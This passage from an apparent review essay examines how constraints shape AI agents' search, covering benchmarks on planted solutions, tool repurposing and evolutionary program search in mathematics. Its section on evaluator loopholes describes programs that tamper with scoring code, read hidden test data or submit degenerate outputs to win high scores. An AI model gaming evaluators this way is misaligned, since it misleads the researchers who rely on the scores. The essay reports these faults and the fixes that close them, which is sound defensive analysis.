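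### Restraint or inattention?

An agent that ignores a planted answer may be showing restraint, because using the answer could be cheating or the file could be a trap. If so, the results are weak evidence about curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GLM-4.7 review attempts in which the agent saw the solution but never used it. GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote and did in the three turns after each sighting, and found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 50% of these attempts, mentioned it but made no plan to look at it in 45%, and expressed a preference for its own approach in 5%. On SWE-bench Verified, 97% of the attempts contained no mention of the solution.

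They also gave gpt-oss-120b a series of hints on Terminal-Bench. When they asked the model, as it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, its use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. When they told it in the task to find and run the file, use rose to 95% and success rose from 56% to 82%. So the model could use the solution once a hint drew its attention to it.

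Neither test rules out restraint. GLM-4.7 could judge only the reasons agents wrote down, and an order to run a file also gives permission to run it. The prompts on all three benchmarks included the words "You must complete the task all by yourself". The rest of that sentence is about not asking the user for help, but a model might still take it to forbid using a ready-made answer.

On Terminal-Bench, however, the prompt included an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered. An agent that left solution.sh unread was disobeying that instruction, so inattention is a better explanation than restraint. The AppWorld agents had no such instruction, and the help text made it clear that the whole answer was available, so restraint could explain more of the result there.

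### Narrow training and repeated attempts

Training can also affect how widely an agent searches. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Command A Reasoning on a broad mix of command-line tasks and another on AppWorld tasks alone, then tested both on AppWorld with the planted solutions.

| Fine-tuned on | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Used the solution at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
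| Broad mix of tasks | 34.5% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| AppWorld tasks only | 44.2% | about 66% | 26.9% |

The narrowly trained model was better with one attempt and slightly worse with ten. The pattern was the same on the original AppWorld, where pass@10 was 64.3% after broad training and 62.0% after narrow training. The researchers trained each version three times and the results overlapped, so the gap at ten attempts may be due to chance.

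The paper concludes that narrow training shrinks the range of solutions an agent explores. The results fit that conclusion, but an agent could also solve more tasks when given ten attempts simply because its failures are less consistent from one attempt to the next.

### Making do with other objects

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can repurpose household objects when the usual tool is missing. They had GPT-5.2 build a catalogue of about 4,000 objects, with their parts, physical properties and possible uses, and turn it into about 14,000 problems. Each problem describes a situation and the intended object alongside 3 to 12 others. The model has to choose an object, a part of it and a way to use it. For instance, the sharp tip of a key can cut open a sealed box.

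The ten models chose the intended object 51.5% of the time on average, but chose both the intended object and the intended part only 19.1% of the time. Qwen3-32B did best, with 62.5% and 25.9%. GPT-5.2, a generally stronger model, scored 52.1% and 18.2%. Scores were lower for rare uses than for common ones, and fell as the number of other objects grew, much as accuracy falls with a longer tool list.

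In a harder version, models had to request each object's description instead of receiving them all at once. On a sample of the problems, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9% to 7.0%. GPT-5.2 answered after an average of 2.6 turns. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the intended object only 8.3% of the time. Like the agents that ignored the planted solutions, it settled on a plan before examining much of what was available.

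These scores probably understate how often models find something that would work, because the benchmark accepts only one answer per problem and marks good ideas its designers didn't foresee as wrong. A grading model rated the feasibility of GPT-5.2's proposals at 4.3 out of 5 when GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, and 4.4 when it chose the intended object and part. The grader preferred the intended solution in more than 95% of comparisons, but it had received the arguments for that solution.

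Qian and colleagues did not run the same problems with the usual tool present, so the benchmark does not show that taking away a tool makes models inventive either. The models they tested, which also include Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, are no longer current.

### When the slow method is good enough

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues studied agents that can succeed without a special tool but may do better with one. In their game, the agent has to open 9 to 11 locked doors. Searching a door produces a random door's key and a shard of some material. The agent can keep searching until it has every key, or it can combine the right two kinds of shard into a machine that supplies the key to any door. Nobody tells it that the machine exists. Random letters replace every object's name, so the agent can't rely on what it learned in training about similar games.

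With ten doors, an agent that only searches needs about 39 actions on average, and the limit is 47. The plain method is therefore possible but risky. The researchers split the chance of success, S, into parts:

S = C · R · E + G

C is the chance that the agent ever holds the right two shards, and R is the chance that it then builds the machine. E is the chance that the agent wins once it has built the machine, and G is the chance that it wins without the machine.

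Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion one. The difference came from R, because the larger models had the right parts but were less likely to combine them. Skipping the machine is sometimes reasonable, since plain searching is quicker for some combinations of doors and shards.

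A second experiment replaced the game with long division. The agent had between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. The prompt said only that the tools existed and that the agent could call them. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the chance of finding the working tool fell from 29% for the smallest to 2% for the largest, while overall success rose from 46% to 88%. The largest solved 157 of 180 problems by doing the division itself, so it had little reason to try the tools. But an agent whose default method works this well may never discover a better one.

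Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues argue that the smallest models tried the tools because they could not do the arithmetic. This suggests that taking away a workable default would make a stronger model explore too. But the older Qwen3 32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still found the working tool only 6% of the time. All these models ran without a reasoning mode, and neither they nor the Claude models in the game are among the strongest now available.

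Telling the models that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which, had a much larger effect. The chance of finding that tool rose from 2% to 60% for the largest Qwen3.5 model and from 6% to 85% for Qwen3 32B. An agent working on an open problem can't be given this hint, because nobody knows in advance whether any of its tools will work.

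## How the statement of the problem limits what a search can find

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, a narrowly stated problem should limit what even the best search can find. If constraints channel useful novelty, limiting the data or the form of the work should lead to better solutions. If the effect depends on what the constraint limits, restricting the solution space should make solutions worse even where limits on data or form improve them.

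Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and the existing records are public.

### Searching by writing programs

In program search, a language model writes programs that either are solutions or look for them. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried on 67 mathematical problems. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, describe an open-source system with a similar loop:

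1. A person writes the problem statement, an evaluator and a simple first program.
2. The model receives one or more earlier programs and writes a changed version.
3. The software runs the new program under limits on time and memory. In CodeEvolve, a program that crashes scores zero.
4. The evaluator scores the output, and the software stores the program with its score.
5. The software picks programs to seed the next round, favouring high scores but keeping some variety, and returns to step 2.

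One standard test is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each circle has two coordinates and a radius, so a solution is a list of 78 numbers. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then adds up the radii.

AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a good list of 78 numbers, although a program could simply print one. It gives each program a fixed time to search, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the model can then start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

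The problem statement determines which solutions are allowed before the model writes anything. Suppose it also limited each circle's radius to 0.1. Twenty-five circles of that size fit in a five-by-five grid, and a 26th with a radius of about 0.041 fits in a gap between four of them, so the radii total about 2.541. The best arrangements without the limit reach about 2.636, using circles with radii of up to about 0.13. With the limit, the radii of 26 circles can't total more than 2.6, so no search could reach 2.636, however many programs the model wrote.

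### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) bears on how often the problem statement, rather than the search method, limits a search. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two very simple methods on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. The first simple method asks the model for about 2,000 programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in rounds of 20 programs, and each time shows the model three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. Neither simple method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

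All three used Gemini 2.5 models, which are no longer current, and had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows four of the nine results. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
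| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the narrow differences could be due to chance. But the methods are very different and still got similar results on most problems, so Gideoni and colleagues suspect they were all approaching a limit set by the problem statement.

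The kissing number is a clear exception. It is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve found one of 593. The $20 searches reached only 402 and 438. The problem statement allowed the better arrangements, so the method, the budget or a lack of expert knowledge must have held these searches back.

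Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) report an experience in *ImprovEvolve* that suggests one reason. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the paper describing the 592-sphere arrangement and asked it to write a program that reproduces the arrangement. This took about 20 exchanges, and early versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. A search that keeps only high-scoring programs would have dropped the idea before it worked.

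Gideoni and colleagues also narrowed three problems on purpose. They report that all three methods reached 2.514 with circles limited to a radius of 0.1. That is less than the simple grid gives, so it is probably a misprint for 2.541. If it isn't, all three methods missed an easy arrangement, and agreement between methods is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems.

### One problem in wider and wider spaces

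The uncertainty inequality is the best evidence for a ceiling, because every method got the same result on it. The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for the Fourier transform can't fall below some constant, whose exact value nobody knows. Any function in the class gives an upper bound on that constant, and a smaller upper bound is a better result.

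No program can search all functions, so somebody has to choose a family of them. AlphaEvolve and the three $20 searches used a family from an earlier mathematical paper:

f(x) = e^(−πx²) · [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)], where z = √(2π) · x

Each H is a fixed polynomial, and the search chooses the numbers α₀ to α₃. The condition f(0) = 0 determines one of them from the others, leaving three to choose. The mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this family, and the searches improved that to 0.3521.

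Gideoni and colleagues then made two changes. They doubled the number of terms from four to eight, so the last polynomial became H₂₈. They also rescaled the polynomials, because H₂₈ normally has a leading coefficient of 2²⁸, or about 268 million, which makes ordinary computer arithmetic unreliable. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as search alone had achieved.

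The wider family contains every function in the old one, with the four new numbers set to zero, so its best possible result is at least as good. The old family had only three numbers to choose, few enough to search thoroughly, and four different systems stopped at the same value, so more attempts or a better search method would almost certainly not have helped. The rescaling may have made the wider family easier to search, but it adds no functions, so it can't have improved the best possible result by itself.

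The result of 0.3482 is not a record. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on a family of functions, each described by the points where it touches zero without crossing it, and got much better bounds.

| How the search describes the function | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Four polynomial terms | 0.3521 |
| Eight polynomial terms, rescaled | 0.3482 |
| Six touching points | 0.3283 |
| Twelve touching points | 0.3216 |

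Three mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102 in unpublished work. Georgiev and colleagues note that the best function may not be smooth enough to belong to the family with touching points, so AlphaEvolve might need another formulation to match that bound.

People chose every one of these families. As Gideoni and colleagues point out, current program-search systems leave the problem's formulation fixed, so they explore freely only within a space that someone else has defined. A stronger agent might widen that space if it were allowed to restate the problem, but this experiment didn't test that. In the web page example, this would mean asking for access to the database after finding that changes to the code bring little improvement.

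### Less data and a well-chosen hint

Other limits and instructions seem to help. To find a construction that works for every size of a problem, Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many sizes at once. The programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small sizes, probably because small cases are simple enough for the pattern to show, while the best known solutions for large cases can be irregular.

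One example is the old puzzle of how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table. If each block has length 1, the limit is ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). AlphaEvolve found the right form within one or two rounds. The prompt hid much of the context, but the model may still have recognised this famous puzzle. Georgiev and colleagues report no scores comparing runs with and without the large cases, so this finding rests on their experience rather than on a controlled test.

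Georgiev and colleagues compared results with and without a hint on a problem about Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q × q points, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the plane has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later found sets that matched it.

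For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 11 times q log q (ignoring constant factors), so the hint made a large difference. It showed that the first solutions were far from the best, without ruling out any set or giving a method. The hint that one unnamed tool would work had a similar effect in the long-division experiment by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues. Neither kind of hint is available on an open problem, but a developer can still name an ambitious target. For example, Kravatskiy and colleagues asked for a score of 3.92 or less on a geometry problem where lower is better, and got a record of 3.9245. Their baseline had the same target, so this doesn't show whether the target helped.

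Hints about method are riskier. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice such as varying the sizes of the circles, thinking about the corners and edges, and using a particular software package. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known total in three runs out of three, compared with one out of three when Gideoni and colleagues removed most of the advice. There were only six runs, and if the prompt made no difference, the four successes would include all three runs with the standard prompt one time in five.

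The same advice made both simple methods worse. The score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sampling in rounds. Gideoni and colleagues think the advice was written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make.

Hints can also cause something like design fixation. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve makes the most of the advice it receives but keeps to the gist of it. On one problem with a known answer of about 1.5675, it quickly found a general construction that gave 1.5 and then stopped improving. After hints from a paper on the problem, it reached about 1.533, still short of the known answer, with constructions that were essentially variations on the hints.

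### A prescribed form for the program

Kravatskiy and colleagues limited the form of the program. AlphaEvolve lets the model write whatever program it likes, as long as the output is a solution. ImprovEvolve requires three separate parts: one that creates a starting solution, one that improves a given solution, and one that disturbs a solution by a chosen amount. A fixed procedure then runs them:

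1. It creates several starting solutions, improves each one and keeps the best.
2. It disturbs the best solution, strongly at first and then more gently, and improves the result each time.
3. It keeps the new solution only if it is at least as good as the old one, and repeats step 2.

They compared this with a system that evolves free-form programs, using the same evolutionary settings and time limits. One task was to fit 11 equal hexagons, each with sides of length 1, into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The other was the second autocorrelation inequality, which asks how closely the convolution of a function with itself can resemble a flat block. The table gives averages over three runs.

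| Task | Free-form program | Three-part program |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the larger hexagon (lower is better) | 3.9309 | 3.9261 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9430 | 0.9494 |

The difference on hexagons is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other difference only just reaches statistical significance. ImprovEvolve's best packing had a side of 3.9245, compared with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve's and 3.9249 for one from conventional optimisation software. The three-part program also transferred better to other numbers of hexagons. Without further evolution, it produced record packings of 12, 15 and 16, whereas the best free-form program produced overlapping hexagons when run for 12.

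The prescribed form made good packings easier to find, but it can't have made any new packing possible, because a free-form program could have contained the same three parts and procedure. Some of the gain must come from the procedure, which Kravatskiy and colleagues adapted from an established method in chemical physics, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing a program into parts helps by itself.

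In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) also chose a form that excludes no solutions. Their problem is usually stated in terms of networks, but language models handle networks poorly, so they used grids of zeros and ones instead. Every network in the problem has a matching grid. The goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid without any three rows and three columns crossing only at ones. They also discouraged programs that relied only on random search. They settled three open cases for less than $30 each, including the 11 × 21 grid, which can hold at most 116 ones. They didn't run the search without these choices, so we can't tell how much the choices helped.

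A limit on data or form changes how likely each attempt is to find a good solution, but in principle the agent can still find any solution. A limit on the solution space can also make each attempt more likely to succeed, but, like the loosely worded ban on caching, it may rule out the best solution.

A program's form can also limit the solution space. For the second autocorrelation inequality, researchers build the function from flat steps, and more steps allow finer shapes. With only 10 steps, the best score Gideoni and colleagues found was 0.868. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. The program that ImprovEvolve evolved used at most 32,768, so it couldn't properly refine AlphaEvolve's solution. A human expert raised the maximum to 1.6 million, removed a rule that erased very small steps, and let the program start from AlphaEvolve's function. The modified program set a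 record of 0.96258, which therefore depended on a wider solution space as well as on the prescribed form.

Georgiev and colleagues learned the same lesson from a failure on the first problem they tried. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function but imposed their own search method, which tried thousands of fixed transformations of each proposal. This method restricted the search and performed badly. Because AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it also found highly irregular ones whose scores the evaluator miscalculated as impossibly high. If they tried the problem again, they would leave the search method open and allow only functions built from steps of a fixed width.

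### High scores for useless programs

The evaluator is part of the problem statement, because its scores determine which programs seed the next round. If it scores something useless highly, the search will tend to produce more of it. The boat-racing agent that circled for points had found a similar fault in the game's scoring.

Georgiev and colleagues saw several such loopholes with AlphaEvolve. Some came from approximation. For example, a condition may have to hold at every point on a line, but if the evaluator checks only a finite number of points, a function can pass the check and still break the condition between them. Other loopholes arose where the evaluation relied on a cheap, unreliable language model. More careful checks take longer. For the uncertainty inequality, the team used both a fast evaluator with approximate arithmetic and a slower one with exact arithmetic.

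Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found similar faults in evaluators that earlier research had used. Their own system, in which a coding agent directs the whole search, needed reliable scores, so they corrected three kinds of fault:

- **Incomplete checks.** The evaluator computed a score without making sure that the output was a solution to the task.
- **Scores that a program could change.** The program ran in the same place as the scoring code and could interfere with it.
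- **Leaked test data.** The program could read data that it was supposed to predict, or pass it on to later programs.

| Task | Score with the fault | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a noisy signal | 0.926, for an output of only two values | 0.727, for the exact correct signal |
| Reordering a table | 0.994, for an output that discarded the table | 0.737, for the best genuine reordering |
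| Balancing a computing workload | 0.44, for programs that read the hidden data | 0.25, before they did so |

On the signal task, a program that interfered with the scoring could get 200 million points. Searching harder does not help in such cases, because a fake solution outranks every real one.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed these loopholes by adding constraints. The evaluator now checks the output against the original data. Submitted programs run separately from the scoring code and can't read the hidden data, and the agent no longer sees what they print. Like a ban on caching, these rules limit the agent's actions and outputs, but nearly everything they exclude is useless. An output that discards the table is original but useless, like Simonton's cinderblock aeroplane. Excluding it sacrifices no useful novelty and stops it from displacing real solutions.

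The correction has a small drawback in that it also hides error messages, which systems such as CodeEvolve show to the model to help it fix its mistakes.

Closing loopholes in the evaluator matters more as the search budget grows. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a fault in the evaluator. A search that tries 20 programs has about a 2% chance of finding such a program, but one that tries 1,000 has about a 63% chance, and later rounds will then build on the fake solution. A larger budget therefore favours a wider solution space but a stricter evaluator.

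A noisy evaluator can also mislead a search, even if it has no loophole. Gideoni and colleagues studied three automated methods for designing scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. Each design answered only 30 questions, three times each, so some scored high by luck. The winning designs lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the following year's questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 points, and did better than any of the winning designs. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising designs on more questions before choosing, independent sampling found a better one.

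A strict evaluator can still score some failures higher than others. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders guided the search better than a count of how many touched. Bhan and colleagues had each program produce two grids. The first earned points only if it broke no rule, while the second earned a small amount for breaking fewer rules than expected. Programs could therefore earn credit for near misses, but an invalid grid still didn't count as a result.

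None of these protections helps if the measure itself is wrong. Even after Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed the length check on the signal task, an overly smooth output could still score higher than the exact correct signal, because the formula rewards smoothness. They kept the formula so their scores would remain comparable with earlier ones.

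## Should people prescribe how an agent searches?

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, an agent should find better solutions by running its own search than by following a human-written procedure. If constraints channel novelty, prescribed steps, such as stating a hypothesis before each test, should keep the agent from drifting through minor variations. If the effect depends on what the constraint limits, rules that protect the scores should help, while rules about what the agent does next should help little or do some harm.

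The constraints here are process constraints, and the solution space stays the same.

### Who chooses the next step?

In program-search systems such as CodeEvolve, people write the search procedure before the run starts. It determines which past attempts the model sees and when the search branches off from an older program instead of refining the best one. The model only writes the next program, usually in a single reply. People can also prescribe how an agent reasons, for instance by requiring it to write down a prediction before each test.

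In an agent-run search, a coding agent decides for itself which past attempts to read, what to test before submitting, and when to give up on an idea. In the slow web page example, a fixed procedure might show the model the three fastest versions so far, all of which probably use caching. An agent that runs its own search could instead ask for the fastest version without caching.

### Thirty fixed strategies

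*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any fixed strategy is reliably better than a very simple one. The simple baseline takes the best program so far, asks the model for several modified versions, scores them and repeats. Each program builds on an earlier one, so this is not independent sampling.

They then rebuilt two well-known systems by adding one part at a time to the baseline. For OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, the parts included keeping several good programs instead of one, sometimes returning to a random earlier program, and running several populations in parallel. For TTT-Discover, they added a tree search, which rates each program by the best score among its descendants and favours programs it has rarely tried to improve.

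The study compared 30 strategies on three mathematical problems, using four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and problem, every strategy could generate the same number of programs, and the study used more than 3.1 million in total.

The best strategy modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one the other 20%. Considered alone, its advantage over the baseline had about a 2% probability of arising by chance. But one of 30 strategies could easily look that good through luck, and correcting for this raised the probability to 68%. The full OpenEvolve recipe ranked last. Each strategy had only five runs per pairing, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

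The results also depended on the problem. Returning to random earlier programs helped two of the models on the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, but it lowered scores for other combinations of model and problem.

Choosing a strategy during the run worked slightly better. Gupta and colleagues started 12 strategies, kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three-quarters. This adds up to five full runs, because (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 5. In simulations that used their recorded runs, this method scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of a randomly chosen strategy. This is evidence against committing to one procedure in advance, but it isn't evidence that an agent would choose better, because people wrote all the strategies and the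 rule for dropping them.

### AgentDiscover

AgentDiscover, the October 2026 system by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, leaves most of the search to a coding agent. They cite Sutton's argument that built-in human knowledge eventually holds a system back. The system works as follows:

1. An agent starts a session with the task, a target score and a summary of the search so far.
2. It queries a database that holds every past program, its score, the idea behind it and the programs it came from.
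3. It runs experiments and, if useful, writes its own tools.
4. It submits a program. A server scores the program and replies with a message that gives the score, the distance to the target and the results from earlier in the session.
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until it stalls or its context becomes expensive to carry. It then records a lesson and stops, and a new agent starts with an empty context but the same database and tools.

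The agent can reproduce many fixed strategies with a single query, such as a query for the best program for each idea, but it can also ignore those strategies. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyse which strategies the agents used.

They tested the system on 24 problems. One was to make a program for a simulated processor finish in as few cycles as possible. All the systems in the table used Claude Opus 5, and each entry is the lowest cycle count that system reached within the budget.

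| System | Who runs the search | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed procedure | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed procedure | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | Procedure that changes when progress stalls | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agent | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | Agent | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival with $100. But CORAL, an earlier agent-run system, lost to EvoX at every budget, so handing the search to an agent is not enough by itself. Agent-run systems did better in five past programming contests. With equal spending on each contest, CORAL beat EvoX in all five, and AgentDiscover beat CORAL in four. AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first in all five original contests and in two others.

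On another 11 problems, Farahbakhsh and colleagues limited submissions to 100 programs instead of matching spending. AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for the best on four. Each of its main results comes from a single run, so narrow wins are weak evidence.

Besides choosing their own next step, the agents can run and debug a program before they submit it, while the fixed procedures score whatever the model first writes. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CORAL* that attempts with local testing improved on the best score more often than the average attempt did. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from extra testing rather than from freedom to direct the search.

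Qu and colleagues also report that CORAL typically needed 5 to 20 scored programs, compared with 60 to 100 for fixed systems. That count leaves out the agent's own tests, so it doesn't show that the search was cheaper. The comparisons at equal spending are better evidence, although the developers of a competing system ran them.

General models have also recently produced major mathematical results with little human direction. For example, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model discovered a faster method for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, refuting a long-standing assumption about how hard the problem is. These results show what a lightly directed model can do, but they are not controlled comparisons, because nobody gave the same model the same problem and budget with a prescribed procedure.

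### The rules AgentDiscover keeps

Although the agent runs the search, it works under many constraints:

- The evaluator stays isolated from the agent and its programs.
- It can read anything in the database but can add to it only through fixed tools that check each entry.
- It may change only a marked part of the starting program.
- Before each submission, it must name the idea it is using and predict the score.
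- Each session has a limit on time and on the number of programs.
- It receives a message after every submission and must write one lesson at the end.
- In nearly all the experiments, it could not search the web for existing results.

Most of these rules protect the scores or the records and leave the choice of idea to the agent. The message after each submission comes closer to directing the search, since it tells an agent that seems stuck to switch to a different idea. Farahbakhsh and colleagues never ran the system without this message, so the message's effect is unknown.

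The researchers did test another kind of steering. Between sessions, an optional second agent reads the search agents' reasoning and results and writes advice on how to search. Its instructions forbid it from ranking approaches or saying what to try next. In each of 15 trials on a scheduling problem, the researchers copied the state of a search, gave the advice to one copy and let the other continue without it. The next agent beat the previous best score within two programs in 73% of cases with advice and 33% without.

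Starting both copies from the same state removes much of the luck from the comparison. But the 15 pairs came from only five original runs, and the advice came from a stronger model than the one doing the search. Advice on method may well help when it responds to how the search has gone, which a procedure that people write in advance can't do.

### The scientific method as a procedure

In *The Little Scientist*, Travis Smith (2026) tested a step-by-step procedure on an agent writing an algorithm to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. In each round, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, test it and then reconcile the result with the prediction.

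The system's algorithm scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. To test whether the procedure was responsible for these results, Smith preregistered a study that removed its parts one at a time, and he later added more versions. All ten versions used the same model, GLM-4.7, and each had ten runs of 15 scored rounds.

He compared them with fresh agents that each made one attempt, with no information about the others. Taking the best of 15 such attempts uses the same number of evaluations as one run. The last column below uses attempts made with the "no procedure" prompt.

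| Version | Average best score after 15 rounds | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, scoring interface, baseline and last attempt | 0.890 | Better |
| Full procedure without reconciliation | 0.854 | Better |
| No procedure, but with record files | 0.850 | Better |
| Full procedure without notes on causes | 0.849 | No clear difference |
| No procedure | 0.846 | No clear difference |
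| *Best of 15 independent attempts* | *0.846* | – |
| Full procedure without predictions | 0.843 | No clear difference |
| Full procedure, feedback reduced to one score | 0.832 | Worse |
| No procedure, feedback reduced to one score | 0.811 | Worse |
| Full procedure with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | Worse |
| Full procedure | 0.794 | Worse |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent sampling. The full procedure did worse than sampling and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for sampling. Most of the extra tokens came from the agent rereading its own context. When Smith compared the versions with attempts made from the full procedure's prompt instead, only the minimal prompt was clearly better.

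The agents followed the steps without learning much from them. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the range the agent had predicted, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. The predictions did not improve during a run. AgentDiscover also requires agents to predict a score before each submission, but nobody has tested whether that step helps there.

In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest why such a procedure might do harm. They argue that a scientist who has to explain while still experimenting will favour experiments that are easy to explain. Smith's results are compatible with this, but he did not test it.

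The study has a single author and centres on one main task and one model. Ten runs per version were too few to reliably detect differences smaller than 0.063, and so too few to rank most of the parts. The gap of 0.096 between the full procedure and the minimal prompt is large enough to trust. Smith had expected that removing parts would not help, so the reversal is an unplanned finding. He also collected no independent attempts with the minimal prompt, so that version's lead over sampling could come from its shorter prompt rather than from building on the last attempt.

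### Does a long search beat repeated sampling?

Both AgentDiscover and *The Little Scientist* provide evidence against prescribing elaborate steps. Their results seem to conflict on whether a long search is valuable. AgentDiscover kept improving as its budget grew, while the agents without a procedure in *The Little Scientist* did no better than 15 separate attempts.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared their system only with other searches that build on earlier programs, not with independent sampling on the same budget, so their results can't show that a long search beats independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues found that independent sampling can match an elaborate system on some problems.

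The tasks may also differ in how much they benefit from building on earlier improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good solution needs five separate improvements and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each one right on any try. Independent attempts would get all five right about once in 100,000 tries, while a search that keeps each improvement before looking for the next would need about 50 tries. If the solution depends on a single idea, both methods need about ten. This assumes the improvements don't interfere with one another and the evaluator can detect each one.

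The processor task probably resembles the case with five improvements. Its starting program takes 147,734 cycles, and the best search reduced this to 960. The DNA task may be closer to the single-idea case, because the model's training text covers decades of standard methods and a lucky first attempt can combine them well.

CORAL provides some support for this explanation. When Qu and colleagues stopped its agent from saving notes and reusable tools, its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. The same change lowered the score on a scheduling problem by less than 3%. In Smith's study, adding a set of record files hardly changed the score of the agent that had no procedure.

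The two studies also measured success differently. On the data that guided the search, Smith's minimal version beat sampling by 0.890 to 0.846. The tie was on 53 other datasets, where the best program from the minimal version scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. Long searches sometimes overfitted the training data. In one run, the score on the other datasets rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the training score kept rising. Sampling had the same problem in one of Smith's two pools, where the attempt with the highest training score did badly on the other datasets.

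On the processor task, this gap can't arise, because a lower cycle count is the goal itself. The programming contests are a better test of whether the gains carry over. Farahbakhsh and colleagues scored the final programs on the official tests instead of the public cases used in the search, and AgentDiscover still did well. A long search can therefore produce gains that carry over, at least with a strong model and a sound evaluator.

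The models and budgets differed too. Smith used GLM-4.7 for 15 scored rounds, while the contest runs used Claude Opus 5 and allowed up to 200 programs. A stronger model may be better at selecting earlier attempts worth building on.

### Anchoring and restarts

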